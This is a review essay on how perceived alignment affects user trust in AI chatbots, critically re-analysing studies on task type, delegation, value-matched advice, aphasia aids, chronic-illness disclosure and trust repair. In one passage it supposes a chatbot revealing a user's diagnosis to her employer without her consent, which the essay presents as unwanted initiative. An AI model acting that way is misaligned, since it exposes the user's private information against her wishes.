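Researchers can vary how often a chatbot agrees with users without changing its accuracy, but only within limits. If users are right 70% of the time and a chatbot is right 80% of the time, they must agree on between 50% and 90% of questions. Researchers could compare one chatbot that agrees with users on 60% of questions with an equally accurate one that agrees on 80%. Pescetelli and Yeung took this approach with virtual advisers, varying agreement while keeping accuracy the same.

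The kind of feedback would matter too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes giving people feedback about the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or both their own first judgement and the AI's. Telling users only their own accuracy would be a particularly good test of whether they treat agreement as evidence. If they do, those who learn that they were guessing should stop trusting the chatbot more when it agrees with them. If agreement still raises their trust, it probably does so for some other reason.

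Users should also rate the chatbot's similarity before they see its answer, unlike the participants in the hostage experiment. Including a neutral chatbot would show whether similarity increases trust or difference reduces it.

Such an experiment would have to be large. Eder and colleagues calculated that they needed about 900 participants for a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Testing whether feedback halves an effect of that size would take many more participants, because the difference between two small effects is harder to detect than either effect alone.

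## How the effect depends on the task and the AI's role

Perceived alignment may affect trust more in some tasks than in others. A person needs only the right number when asking a chatbot to finish a number series, but may also want it to share their priorities when asking whether to go back to work. The AI's role may matter too, since people can ignore bad advice but may be unable to undo something an AI has done for them.

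### Four kinds of task

Liang and colleagues compared four kinds of task from Joseph McGrath's 1984 classification of group work. They randomly assigned 236 people to one task each. Participants did the task alone, wrote down the steps they took, and then saw screenshots of ChatGPT's answer and how ChatGPT had reached it. They rated how similar ChatGPT was to them, how much they trusted it with the task, and whether they would use it for similar tasks.

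The researchers expected people to trust ChatGPT more in decision-making and planning tasks if it seemed similar to them, because these tasks have no single correct answer and people want their own preferences to count. They expected no such link in the creative task, because people would want ideas that were new to them, or in the number puzzle, because people would care only about the right answer.

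The table shows how many standard deviations trust rose for each standard deviation of similarity.

| Kind of task | What participants did | People | Link between similarity and trust | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Solved an island survival problem | 58 | 0.494 | 0.303 to 0.768 |
| Creative | Thought of alternative uses for an object | 62 | 0.357 | 0.072 to 0.641 |
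| Planning | Planned a visit to a city | 61 | 0.324 | 0.025 to 0.608 |
| One right answer | Completed a number series | 55 | 0.213 | −0.048 to 0.368 |

The prediction about creative work was wrong. One participant wrote that ChatGPT's answers were what humans would say, which made them "accurate and trustable". This participant treated agreement with people in general, rather than with the user, as a sign of accuracy. Another would have doubted that ChatGPT could help if it had listed none of the participant's own ideas. Liang and colleagues suggest that people feel reassured they are on the right track when ChatGPT's list overlaps with their own.

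Liang and colleagues' figure for the creative task is slightly higher than their figure for planning, so their results give no reason to treat the two differently. Yet they describe the link as weaker in the creative task than in the other tasks, and advise designers to focus on similarity for planning and decisions.

The experiment also measured how strongly trust was associated with people's intention to use ChatGPT again. Multiplying the similarity-trust coefficient by the trust-intention coefficient gives the indirect effect, the part of the association between similarity and intention that runs through trust. In the decision task, it is 0.494 × 0.683 ≈ 0.34, so an increase of one standard deviation in similarity is associated, through trust, with an increase of about a third of a standard deviation in intention. In the planning task, it is 0.324 × 0.792 ≈ 0.26.

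For the remaining two tasks, the paper reports values of 0.498 and 0.484 for the link between trust and intention but labels both as the creative task, presumably by mistake. Swapping them barely changes the indirect effect, which is between 0.17 and 0.18 for the creative task and between 0.10 and 0.11 for the number puzzle.

All these products probably overstate the influence of trust, because the questions on trust and intention overlap. One of the four intention items asks whether people would feel confident in ChatGPT's ability to handle a similar task, which is close to an item on trust.

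### Whether the tasks really differ

Similarity significantly predicted trust in three tasks but not in the number puzzle. The interval for the number puzzle runs from just below zero to 0.368, so the data are compatible with no link, but also with links as strong as those estimated for planning and the creative task. The experiment therefore does not show that similarity is irrelevant to trust when a question has one right answer.

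Liang and colleagues do not report a direct test of the difference between the two tasks, which is needed to tell whether they differ, but their intervals can be used for a rough one. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so the standard error is 0.119 for the decision task and 0.106 for the puzzle. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(0.119² + 0.106²), or about 0.16. The difference is 0.494 − 0.213 ≈ 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.59.

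That interval includes zero, so even the difference between the decision task and the puzzle is just short of statistical significance. The puzzle differs from the creative task by 0.14 and from the planning task by 0.11, and both differences are smaller than their standard errors of about 0.18.

The intervals for the decision task and the puzzle also overlap, between 0.303 and 0.368. This is consistent with the direct calculation, although two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. The results are weak evidence that similarity matters more for decisions than for puzzles, and a larger experiment might confirm it.

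Such an experiment would also need several examples of each kind of task. With only one of each, any difference might be due to something particular to the island problem or the number series. A survival problem is also an odd example of a decision with no right answer, since presumably only some choices would keep people alive.

People may also have differed less in how much they trusted ChatGPT on the number-series puzzle. Liang and colleagues had checked beforehand that it did all four tasks well. If nearly everyone who saw it complete the puzzle trusted it to do so, there would have been little variation in trust for similarity to predict.

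Liang and colleagues assigned the tasks at random but did not control how similar ChatGPT seemed, so within each task a good answer could have raised ratings of both similarity and trust. Li and Xu controlled how closely an AI's values matched each person's and found that people preferred the closer match even for advice on questions of fact. This is another reason to doubt that similarity stops mattering when a question has a correct answer.

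### Correcting mistakes and correcting opinions

Tasks also differ in what users can do when they disagree with an AI. If the AI is plainly wrong, they can only correct it, but on matters of opinion they can try to bring its answers closer to their own views. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) studied both situations in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*.

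In the first experiment, 107 people checked 90 pictures in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also deleted mistaken boxes and drew missing ones. Whether a picture contains a face is a matter of fact, so the task left no room for differences of opinion.

The next two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 people from a university computing department, used 45 extracts from history and computer science textbooks. A system predicted the subject of each extract and highlighted the five words that had most influenced its prediction. Each extract had a correct subject, but the choice of words that best revealed it was partly a matter of opinion. Some participants could replace the system's five words with their own.

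The system's accuracy stayed at 80% in all three experiments, although the researchers told many participants that it was learning from their feedback. Participants estimated its accuracy after each round. Between the first round and the last, the average estimate fell among those who checked faces and rose among those who checked extracts.

People checking faces viewed the system's changes more negatively if they redrew the boxes than if they only marked its results. For people checking extracts, the kind of feedback made no detectable difference. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that redrawing a box feels to users like repairing a faulty machine, whereas choosing better words feels like teaching it their way of thinking. If so, tasks that leave room for opinion give users more chance to feel that an AI is adopting their approach.

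However, participants who checked extracts without believing that they were teaching the system also thought it was improving. Another explanation from Honeycutt and colleagues, which would cover these participants too, is that people came to accept the system's reasoning as they saw more of it. If so, the user would have moved towards the AI's approach, and the two would have seemed better aligned although the AI had not changed. The researchers did not ask participants whether the system seemed to think as they did, so this remains a guess.

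The paper's abstract also reports that giving feedback on faces lowered trust, but the first experiment found no significant effect on trust. The evidence for the abstract's claim comes mainly from the team's earlier work, from 2020. The three experiments also can't show that room for opinion caused the difference in results, because only the system that read extracts explained its guesses, and those explanations could have improved people's view of it.

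In the experiments, participants checked every answer themselves and still thought, on average, that the AI's accuracy was changing when it was constant. They erred in opposite directions in different tasks. This fits poorly with the competence view, which predicts that perceived alignment will lose its influence as people learn how accurate an AI is.

### When the AI has a different goal

In Liang and colleagues' tasks, ChatGPT and the participant had the same goal. Lee's (2024) master's thesis at Arizona State University, *Influence of Goal Alignment on Delegation Decisions to Human and Automated Collaborators*, tested what happens when goals differ. The 132 participants imagined that they were doctors who could treat only 13 of 20 patients. Each patient had separate scores of one to five points for profit, the value of building a relationship with them, and the severity of their condition.

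Lee gave participants two goals, to get the highest total score and to earn at least 10 more relationship points than profit points. The clinic would lose a tenth of its clients for every point they fell short of the second goal.

After choosing their patients, participants learned that a collaborator had also chosen from the same list. Lee described the collaborator as either a person or an automated system, and as either sharing the two goals or prioritizing the wrong kind of points. Participants saw the collaborator's scores but not which patients it had picked. They could then keep their own selection or delegate the decision by accepting the collaborator's.

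None of the 66 people with a misaligned collaborator delegated to it, while 39 of the 66 with an aligned one did. This does not show that people reject a collaborator for its goals, because the misaligned collaborator's selection missed the target and so carried a penalty. Anyone comparing the scores would have rejected it, even without considering its goals. A better test would include a collaborator that gave more weight to profit but produced an equally good selection.

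The aligned collaborators were also not necessarily aligned with the participant, because they shared Lee's goals. In interviews afterwards, 42 of the 132 participants turned out to have followed their own goals. Of these, 38 had put the severity of patients' conditions first, and several said that anyone in healthcare should. Participants who prioritized severity scored about 146 points on average, out of a possible 153. A collaborator that maximized the total score would have seemed to them to have the wrong priorities, which may be one reason why 27 people rejected an aligned collaborator.

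Ten participants had reached the best possible score by themselves, the same score as their aligned collaborator, so delegating would not have changed their result. Five of them still delegated. Some of the decisions to delegate must therefore have had causes other than the quality of the recommendation.

One such cause was whether the collaborator was human. Of the 39 people who delegated, 24 delegated to a person and 15 to an automated system. Lee found no significant difference between these numbers (p = 0.15), but the test excluded people who did not delegate. If the two groups were the same size, 73% delegated to the aligned human and 45% to the aligned system. A standard test on those percentages gives p ≈ 0.02, or just under 0.05 with a correction for small samples.

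Some participants said they had accepted the human's selection to spare the person's feelings or help their career. They also expected that they could discuss the reasoning with a human collaborator, but rarely thought this possible with an automated one. People who use chatbots every day might no longer assume that they can't discuss reasoning with an automated collaborator.

Users often leave their goals unstated, so an AI has to work them out. *Understanding successful human–AI teaming* (Attig, Winzer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on correcting encyclopedia articles with four chatbots. Participants preferred the chatbot that went beyond the wording of a request to serve its underlying aim. They rated it higher on measures including trustworthiness, warmth and competence than the one that followed the wording rigidly and those that missed the aim.

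Suppose the woman planning her return to work asks a chatbot to write to her manager requesting four days a week. A literal chatbot writes that letter. One that considers her aim might remember that her weeks are unpredictable and ask for hours she can move from day to day. But if it also described her diagnosis to make the request more convincing, it would be taking initiative in a way she had not chosen. Attig and colleagues conclude that users welcome an AI's autonomy only if it does not undermine their goals.

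As in Lee's experiment, the chatbot that served the user's aim also did more useful work, so people may have rewarded its competence. It also had an easier job than most chatbots, because the researchers had set the aim and there was a correct guess about what the user wanted. Nearly a third of Lee's participants followed their own goals even after hearing exactly what they were supposed to achieve, so a chatbot that relied on the stated goals would have misread them.

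### Sharing a decision or sharing the reasons

In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Eunkyu Park and colleagues distinguish two ways an AI's advice can match a user's values, either of which can occur without the other. Decision alignment means that the AI recommends the option the user's measured values favour. Reason alignment means that it justifies its recommendation by values the user holds.

Suppose the woman cares more about her health than her career, and is deciding whether to ask for part-time hours or apply for a promotion. A chatbot that recommends part-time hours to protect her health matches both her decision and her reasons. If it recommends them because careful planning will impress her manager, it matches only her decision. If it recommends the promotion because a senior job would let her rest when she needs to, it matches only her reasons.

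Park and colleagues tested how people choose between such advisers. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a 21-item questionnaire on their values. Each person then read eight everyday dilemmas, four that set concern for others against personal success and four that set independence against security or other people's expectations.

For every dilemma, participants saw replies from three AI advisers, labelled only Blue, Green and Pink. Each adviser's replies related to the participant's values in the same way throughout. In one dilemma, the user's best friend Maya is having a 30th birthday party, but the user is exhausted and has a presentation to prepare for Monday. The table shows the replies for a participant who ranked caring for others above achievement, and how often participants chose each adviser across all eight dilemmas.

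| Adviser shares | Recommendation | Reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go to the party | Maya should not face the day without a close friend | 31% |
| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping a commitment under pressure builds a strong reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home and work | An exhausted guest cannot be warm, and the friendship needs care that lasts | 40% |

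After each dilemma, participants said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They preferred the adviser that shared only their reasons over the fully aligned one by 8.3 percentage points (95% CI 2.7 to 13.7), and over the one that shared only their decision by 10.1 points (95% CI 3.9 to 16.2).

Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to their own decision if the adviser defends it in terms they accept. That would support the idea that differences between a person and an AI can be useful, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone reconsidered a decision.

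Park and colleagues also never asked participants what they would have done. They inferred the "aligned" decision from the questionnaire, assuming that each person would follow whichever of the two competing values they scored higher. They acknowledge that this decision matches people's measured values, but not necessarily the decisions people would make.

Another of the dilemmas shows that people can hold a value without favouring the choice the researchers matched to it. A pianist's friend Sarah regularly asks her to play at charity events for nothing, although Sarah pays the other performers. Sarah's biggest fundraiser now clashes with a paid engagement. Under the researchers' rule, anyone who ranks caring for others above achievement should favour playing for free, but plenty of caring people would ask for a fee. The adviser that supposedly shared only these participants' reasons recommended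 a fee, to stop resentment from spoiling the friendship. A participant who wanted to charge Sarah would therefore have agreed with both the adviser's recommendation and its reasons.

The whole result could be explained if participants ignored the reasons and picked whichever adviser recommended what they would do themselves, choosing at random if two did. If the questionnaire predicted their decisions 60% of the time, the two advisers that recommended the predicted option would each get about 30% of the choices, and the only adviser that recommended the alternative would get the other 40%. The actual figures were 31%, 29% and 40%. On this account, participants were looking for agreement, and they chose the adviser that seemed to disagree with them most often only because choices for the predicted option were split between the other two.

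The sample makes this explanation more plausible, since 88% of participants put concern for others ahead of personal success on the questionnaire. So in half the dilemmas, the adviser that shared only their reasons usually told them to do the more self-interested thing for a considerate reason. Someone who is tired and wants to miss a party may welcome that advice. The preference for this adviser was stronger in those dilemmas than in the ones about independence.

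The experiment offers little evidence that shared reasons attracted people. The fully aligned adviser and the one that shared only the decision always made the same recommendation and differed only in their reasons. Participants chose them almost equally often, with a gap of 1.9 points (interval −3.7 to 7.2). Many participants may have barely noticed the difference. Park and colleagues asked other people to compare pairs of replies that made the same recommendation, and these raters found the reasons only moderately distinct, at 3.02 out of 5 on average.

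When 95 participants explained which adviser they preferred overall, some said that it matched their own views. This explanation was about as common among those who preferred the fully aligned adviser (9 people) as among those who preferred the one that shared only their decision (12) or only their reasons (10). The advisers' actual alignment may therefore have been only weakly related to how aligned they seemed, but Park and colleagues did not have participants rate perceived alignment directly.

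Asking participants what they would do before they see any advice would help to separate the explanations, because researchers would then know which adviser agrees with them. Park and colleagues asked this of the people who checked their dilemmas, and also gave them the values questionnaire, but do not report how well values predicted the answers.

The other change would be to add a fourth adviser that shares neither the participant's decision nor their reasons. The researchers had written suitable replies but showed each participant only three of the four. The 40% adviser would easily beat the new one if people liked it for its reasons, but would lose about half its support to the new one if they liked it for its decision, which both would share.

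### From asking for advice to handing over the task

Liang and colleagues suspected that people might want an AI similar to them to act for them and one that differs from them to help them think. The second half of Park and colleagues' experiment bears on this idea. For each of six new tasks, such as apologizing to a friend, screening job applicants or dividing $1,000 among charities, participants chose which of the same three advisers they would consult and which they would allow to act on their behalf. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to write back themselves or have an adviser draft the reply.

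Participants could now refuse all three advisers. They also had to choose without seeing any adviser's advice, though they could review a summary of each one's earlier decisions. The table shows how often participants refused and how far the fully aligned adviser led the one that shared only their reasons. Negative figures mean the fully aligned adviser was behind.

| Adviser's role | Refused all advisers | Lead of the fully aligned adviser, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
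|---|---|---|---|
| Asking about a dilemma | Not possible | −8.3 | −13.7 to −2.7 |
| Consulting on a new task | 12% | 6.7 | −2.8 to 16.1 |
| Drafting a reply | 27% | 8.9 | −2.3 to 20.1 |
| Acting for the user | 38% | 1.6 | −9.6 to 12.9 |

Among the 114 people who accepted an adviser at least once, preference shifted by 12.9 points (interval 5.0 to 20.6) towards the fully aligned adviser between the dilemmas and the new tasks, so some change almost certainly took place. But the fully aligned adviser did not have a reliable lead in any of the three new roles, so the clearer conclusion is that the other adviser lost its advantage.

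The fully aligned adviser's lead was smallest when participants were handing over the task, though the intervals are too wide to say that the roles differed. If people want a similar AI to act for them, the lead should have been largest there. Park and colleagues suggest that people who give up control pay more attention to the decisions an adviser would make, but they caution that the tasks and the available information changed along with the role.

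The missing replies may be enough to explain the shift. If participants had been choosing the adviser who recommended what they would do themselves, they could no longer identify that adviser without the replies, and their choices would have become more even. When participants chose who should act, the three advisers did receive nearly equal shares.

The rise in refusals is easier to interpret because participants considered both consulting an adviser and letting it act for them on the same six tasks. They were 26 percentage points (interval 19.8 to 32.2) more likely to refuse all the advisers when an adviser would act for them. The figure for drafting is less comparable because it comes from different situations. One of the advisers on offer always matched the participant's measured values in both its decisions and its reasons, so this match was often not enough for people to hand over a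 task.

Some refusals may have had nothing to do with trust. For example, an apology that an AI writes and sends may not count as an apology, however well it matches the sender's values. But a wish to seem sincere cannot explain most of the refusals, because participants refused to let an adviser act about as often in tasks such as screening applicants and moderating a forum (40%) as in personal messages (37%). The tasks were also all imaginary, and someone with 200 real job applications to screen might be more willing to accept help, or more worried about the consequences of a mistake.

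People with clearer priorities were also more likely to refuse advice or a draft. Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by the gap between their scores for the competing values. The third with the smallest gaps refused to consult any adviser 5% of the time and refused a draft 16% of the time, compared with 17% and 41% for the third with the largest gaps. There was no clear pattern for letting an adviser act. The researchers did not plan this analysis in detail beforehand, so the result needs confirming, but it runs against the idea that people with strong values are the keenest to use an AI that shares them. Those people may have felt less need for advice.

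## When the AI's framing does not fit the user's experience

An AI can share a user's values and still misunderstand what they say, what they need or how they live. It may have all its facts right when this happens. The woman planning her return to work could run into four such failures:

- The chatbot mistakes what she meant. She says that she can manage six hours on a good day, and it plans six hours every day.
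- It answers her literal question and misses the purpose. She asks how long sick leave can last, hoping to learn whether her job is safe, and it gives her a number of weeks.
- It reasons by a method she would not use. It averages her good and bad days, while she plans from the worst ones.
- It describes her life in terms she rejects. It calls her illness a battle that she is winning.

An AI system fails at goal alignment when it misses the user's purpose, at approach alignment when its method feels alien to them, and at perspective alignment when it describes their experience in a way they don't welcome. Misunderstanding the user's words can lead to any of these failures.

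### Mistaking the words or the purpose

Aphasia, which often follows a stroke, makes it hard to find words, form sentences or understand speech. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2025) worked with 11 people with aphasia in *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC*. Seven described in interviews what they wanted from AI. Eight people, including four of those seven, then tried four prototype communication aids over two one-hour video calls.

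One prototype asked users about an experience and wrote a summary for them to share later. A man told it, "I go to London for to eat, and it is awesome." The software mistook "to eat" for "Eid", the Muslim festival, and described a memorable celebration in London. He called this "not good at all". He called a revised summary, which said he had a great time and mentioned the sushi, "really good".

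He could spot the mistake at once because he knew why he had gone to London, but people who spot a mistake cannot always fix it. Another man typed "I went to Balti", meaning Baltimore, and a prototype that checks sentences suggested Lahore, Gilgit and Karachi, presumably because the Balti people live in northern Pakistan. These suggestions did not help him because he could not retrieve the name himself.

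A third prototype built sentences from keywords. A woman who wanted to ask a colleague about buying a ticket entered "employee, date, theater", and one of its suggestions was "Is the employee scheduled to work at the theater today?" This included all her keywords but was not the question she wanted to ask. The software had little indication of her meaning without the word "ticket", but people with aphasia need such a tool because they cannot always supply the missing word.

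Mao and colleagues conclude that these mismatches reduced trust. They base this on what participants said and do not report how trust changed after each error. Participants' reactions varied. One woman blamed herself for repeating words when she was nervous, and three participants expected the picture-based prototype to improve with time. Participants also expressed strong trust in the keyword prototype despite its mistakes. Mao and colleagues suggest this was because it offered several sentences to choose from and edit.

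An AI can miss the user's purpose even when everything it writes is true. For *The Labor of Storytelling*, Goel, Mott and Ford (2026) interviewed 21 adults in the US with chronic illnesses for about 90 minutes each. Each participant brought a real situation in which they had to explain their illness to someone, such as a doctor or an employer, and used a prototype to work through it. The prototype asked about the illness, listed its interpretation of the answers, and wrote three versions of the account for the chosen audience.

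One man with chronic pancreatitis objected strongly to a draft for his workplace because it mentioned medication he took. He expected the AI to foresee the consequences of telling an employer. The draft may have been accurate about the medication, but people who write to an employer about an illness usually want to get support without revealing more than they need to. Unlike the man who went to London to eat, he could not have found the fault by checking the draft against the facts.

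### Reasoning by another method

Some researchers have tried to build AI that makes moral decisions as people would, by fitting mathematical models to people's recorded choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public about who should receive a donated kidney, to see what such models leave out. Participants said which facts about patients mattered, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasoning.

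Many existing models are linear. They multiply each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and add up the results. Half the participants reasoned in ways that do not fit this, for example by ignoring a fact until it passed some threshold. One participant cared whether a patient had dependents but not whether there were one or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way.

A small example shows why no linear model can copy that rule. Suppose someone thinks that having any dependents at all outweighs two extra years of life, and faces these choices:

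| Choice | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the kidney |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One dependent, would gain 10 years | No dependents, would gain 12 years | A, the only one with a dependent |
| 2 | Two dependents, would gain 10 years | One dependent, would gain 12 years | B, since both have dependents |

A linear model scores each patient as the years gained plus some number *w* for each dependent. Getting the first choice right requires 10 + *w* > 12, so *w* must be more than 2. Getting the second right requires 12 + *w* > 10 + 2*w*, so *w* must be less than 2, and no value of *w* satisfies both.

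People can also reach the same decision by different methods. Two participants both chose patient A over patient B. One refused to consider how long the patients had been waiting or how many hours they could work afterwards. The other gave patient B a point for each of those facts, gave patient A three points for other facts, and compared the totals. An AI that reasoned like the second participant would make the same choice as the first, but it would count facts that the first had refused to consider.

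One participant worried about this mismatch, saying of AI systems, "They don't think like me." But the participants were imagining an AI, so the interviews cannot show how much trust people would lose in one they had used. The criticism of linear models also applies less to chatbots, which can follow a threshold if a user states it, though users may find it hard to state. Four participants changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their views, and six were unsure of their judgements, so there was not always a settled method for an AI to copy.

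A difference in method can be more disruptive when the user has no time to think about it. In *The Interviewer's Perspective* (Liu, Dai and McGrenere, 2026), 18 people with interviewing experience each conducted three simulated video interviews. The first was always without AI. In the other two, an AI assistant followed the conversation and suggested what to ask next, either as keywords on request or as full questions that appeared automatically. A research assistant played the interviewee, but the interviewers believed she was a real participant.

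Interviewers asked an average of 5.8 follow-up questions without AI, 9.8 with the keywords and 8.7 with the full questions. About three questions in each assisted interview came from the AI, and the number that interviewers came up with on their own hardly changed. They also rated the assisted interviews slightly higher for quality, but by then they had practised on the same interviewee, which may explain some of the improvement.

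The assistant sometimes told interviewers to move on when they saw more to explore. One novice said this made him wonder, "am I doing something wrong for wanting to ask questions?" Another interviewer described "creative shadowing", in which the AI's idea displaced the one she had been forming. In both cases, the mismatch seems to have weakened the interviewer's confidence in their own thinking at least as much as their trust in the AI, as it did for the woman with aphasia who blamed herself.

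### Describing a life in terms its owner rejects

Some users object to the standpoint from which an AI describes them, as Liang and Banks's participants did when they said that ChatGPT lacked their personal perspective. For *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026) held a two-day design workshop with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino people aged 18 to 24. Participants felt that chatbots gave generic advice that treated parental pressure, the stigma of mental illness and immigration as individual problems. A chatbot might, for instance, tell someone to put their own wishes first without asking how that would affect their family. This advice could be sound for many young adults but assume a kind of family life that the user does not recognize.

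An AI can reach the same judgement as users but explain it in a way they dislike. Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha's *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) asked 130 disabled people and four language models to rate how ableist (prejudiced against disabled people) social media comments were, from 1 to 10. Most of the 200 comments were ableist. For those comments, GPT-4's average rating was 7.7 and the disabled raters' was 7.2, a difference that was not statistically significant.

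Another 40 disabled people then evaluated the models' explanations. They appreciated that the models recognized common kinds of ableism, but found the explanations generic, clinical and judgmental. When a commenter hoped that God would take away someone's wheelchair forever, Google's Gemini called the comment "extremely malicious". One participant thought that people who say such things may not realize that some people need a wheelchair permanently. The models' explanations may lack detail partly because they were short, since GPT-4's averaged 12 words and disabled people's averaged 35. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may write differently.

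But disabled users do not all reject the same framing. *Cripping AI* (2026) argues that many AI systems treat disability as a medical deficit to fix, for example by correcting dysfluent speech. Yet some people with aphasia wanted that kind of help. One man gave a prototype a broken account of lighting candles and praying, and it returned a tidy summary. "I was messing up, but they helped me organize it," he said. "Now it's nice."

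Participants in the chronic illness study also differed over whether a text was still theirs once an AI had rewritten it. One said that AI writing could lose "the tone, or the nuance, or the humor" and did not sound like him. Another was not worried that the recipient would detect the AI, but still rewrote its drafts to feel more like their own words. A third considered an AI-written account of her experience her own because the system was "only giving back what I put in".

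Advice that doesn't fit a user's culture can be unusable as well as unwelcome. In *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of chatbots for menstrual health, a woman who asked ChatGPT about pain received suggestions such as lying under a tree. Women in her community lacked private outdoor space, and lying there would have been considered immodest. Tests of chatbots can also contain cultural assumptions. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes an Indian chatbot that answered a question about the cost of fertility treatment with Indian prices in rupees. A health benchmark marked the answer wrong because it didn't give prices in dollars for several world regions.

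People may still rely on an AI whose perspective they know differs from their own. *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations* (2025), an analysis of 238 prompts, found that users sought advice on health, relationships and life decisions while acknowledging ChatGPT's cultural limitations. The cost of therapy in India may be one reason. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites research in which autistic workers treated a language model as "the only thing I can trust" for help with communication. It also cites research in which disabled people found such models reductive. A poor fit may matter less to people whose alternatives are expensive, unavailable or less patient.

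Users may also adapt to the AI until the difference between its framing and their own is hard to notice. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 118 Indian and American participants to write with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026), a study of social media posts about autistic people's use of ChatGPT, warns of "automated masking", in which the chatbot helps users fit in with non-autistic people at the expense of their own voice. Such users might report that the AI expresses things as they would because they have adopted its way of writing.

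It is unclear how widely these findings apply. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country survey on using AI for emotional support, found that people's perceptions differed between English-speaking countries and continental Europe, even after controlling for demographics. "Western" may therefore be too broad a category for predicting whose standpoint a chatbot will seem to share. The survey leaves non-Western countries to future research.

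### When a mismatch should lower trust

When an AI's framing feels wrong to a user, the AI may have misunderstood the user, or it may be offering a correction the user needs. One woman in the chronic illness study, who has lupus and a muscle-weakening disease, recorded her bad days in ChatGPT. When a doctor asked how she had been, she would first say she had been fine, but her log could show that her blood pressure had been high for a week. If she had trusted ChatGPT less for contradicting her, she would have given her doctor a worse account.

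Whether a user should trust the AI less depends partly on who has the better evidence. A log of daily readings is usually more reliable than a patient's memory of the week. But the woman planning her return to work knows best whether she thinks of her illness as a battle, and if she doesn't, a chatbot that keeps using the word is wrong about her. Many disagreements fall between these two cases. If the chatbot says she is ready for longer hours and she feels she isn't, her records and her sense of her own body are both evidence, but neither is conclusive.

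It also depends on what else the error is likely to affect. Confusing "to eat" with "Eid" is a reason to check the software's transcription, but it is little evidence of how well the software can organize a story. Mentioning medication in a letter to an employer is more worrying, because a system that overlooks one consequence of disclosure may overlook others that the user also misses. If a chatbot tells the woman that she is nearly back to normal, she should check whether its plan assumes a recovery. If the plan still allows for bad weeks, she can ignore the remark.

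Some people want an AI because it differs from them. Three participants in the kidney study hoped it would be more objective about matters where they felt biased, such as how much weight to give to dependents. The interviewers also valued questions they would not have thought of, though one estimated that only 10%, or perhaps 2%, of the suggestions were truly new. Liu and colleagues describe a range between AI as a "second self", which follows the user's thinking, and AI as a "second mind", which extends it. The interviewers wanted both at different moments in the same conversation.

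A mistake can be useful if it reveals a risk. When a woman with aphasia said "Sunday" to a prototype that illustrates what users say, it showed her an ice cream sundae. She said that without this mistake she would not have realized such a misunderstanding was possible. The picture showed her the error before she had confused anyone else. That was arguably a reason to put more trust in checking her words against pictures, though it also gave her a reason to doubt the software's speech recognition.

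Feeling understood can mislead users too. When the chronic illness prototype listed what it had gathered about one participant, she felt "really understood and heard". The list was good evidence that it had recorded her account correctly, but not that it could advise her well on what to tell her employer. Goel and colleagues suggest that people's reliance may depend as much on feeling understood as on the system's demonstrated competence.

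### Repairs and whether they restored trust

The most direct way to fix a poor fit is to correct the AI. In the chronic illness study, participants valued being able to review the prototype's list of statements before it wrote anything, and seeing a panel that showed what each version of their account had left out. Many also wanted to edit in finer detail, by keeping a passage from one version and rewriting another. Participants said trust grew over repeated use, as they checked answers and compared models, and as the AI came to represent their condition and history accurately. But Goel and colleagues did not measure trust before and after a correction, and neither did Mao and colleagues when the man with aphasia received a better summary.

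Having to correct an AI may make it look worse, as it did for the people who redrew boxes around faces in the experiment by Honeycutt and colleagues. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested what happens when a chatbot corrects itself instead. They had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot named Drew, which made a false statement about food or sleep, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Then, at random, either Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the mistake. All three corrections reduced belief in the statement about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself, compared with 4.8 when the expert chatbot or the web page corrected it.

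Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction avoided damage to Drew's credibility, but they measured trust only at the end and had no comparison group in which Drew made no mistakes. The experiment shows that Drew had a better reputation when it corrected itself than when the correction came from outside, but not that trust returned to its original level. Drew's error was also about the world rather than the user. When an AI misreads a user, it may not be able to detect the mistake until the user points it out.

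Apologies have a mixed record of restoring trust. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) found that people broadly preferred chatbot apologies that explained the mistake, although this varied with the mistake and the person, and preferring an apology does not necessarily mean trusting the chatbot again. *When Robots Say No* (2025) reviews research in which a robot's apologies, denials, promises and explanations did not return trust to its earlier level, though the robot kept making mistakes and may have left too little time for trust to recover. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), such repairs become less effective as failures accumulate, and a broken promise reduces trust more than a simpler repair that fails. Improvement seems to work better than words. Sen and Lee cite a study in which trust rose above its starting level after a robot showed that it had improved.

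Users can also try to prevent a mismatch by telling the AI more about themselves. Jeon and colleagues' participants designed chatbots that would begin by asking about things such as ethnicity and household. They did not test whether this would increase trust, and they rarely discussed what it would mean for their privacy.

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, show how this kind of context can backfire. They wrote everyday dilemmas based on 12 stereotypes about autism, such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a draining day. They generated 345,000 responses from six language models, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. With the statement, the models more often advised users to avoid social events, confrontation, new experiences and romance. Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic people. Some found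 such advice affirming, while others found it infantilizing or thought it would hold people back.

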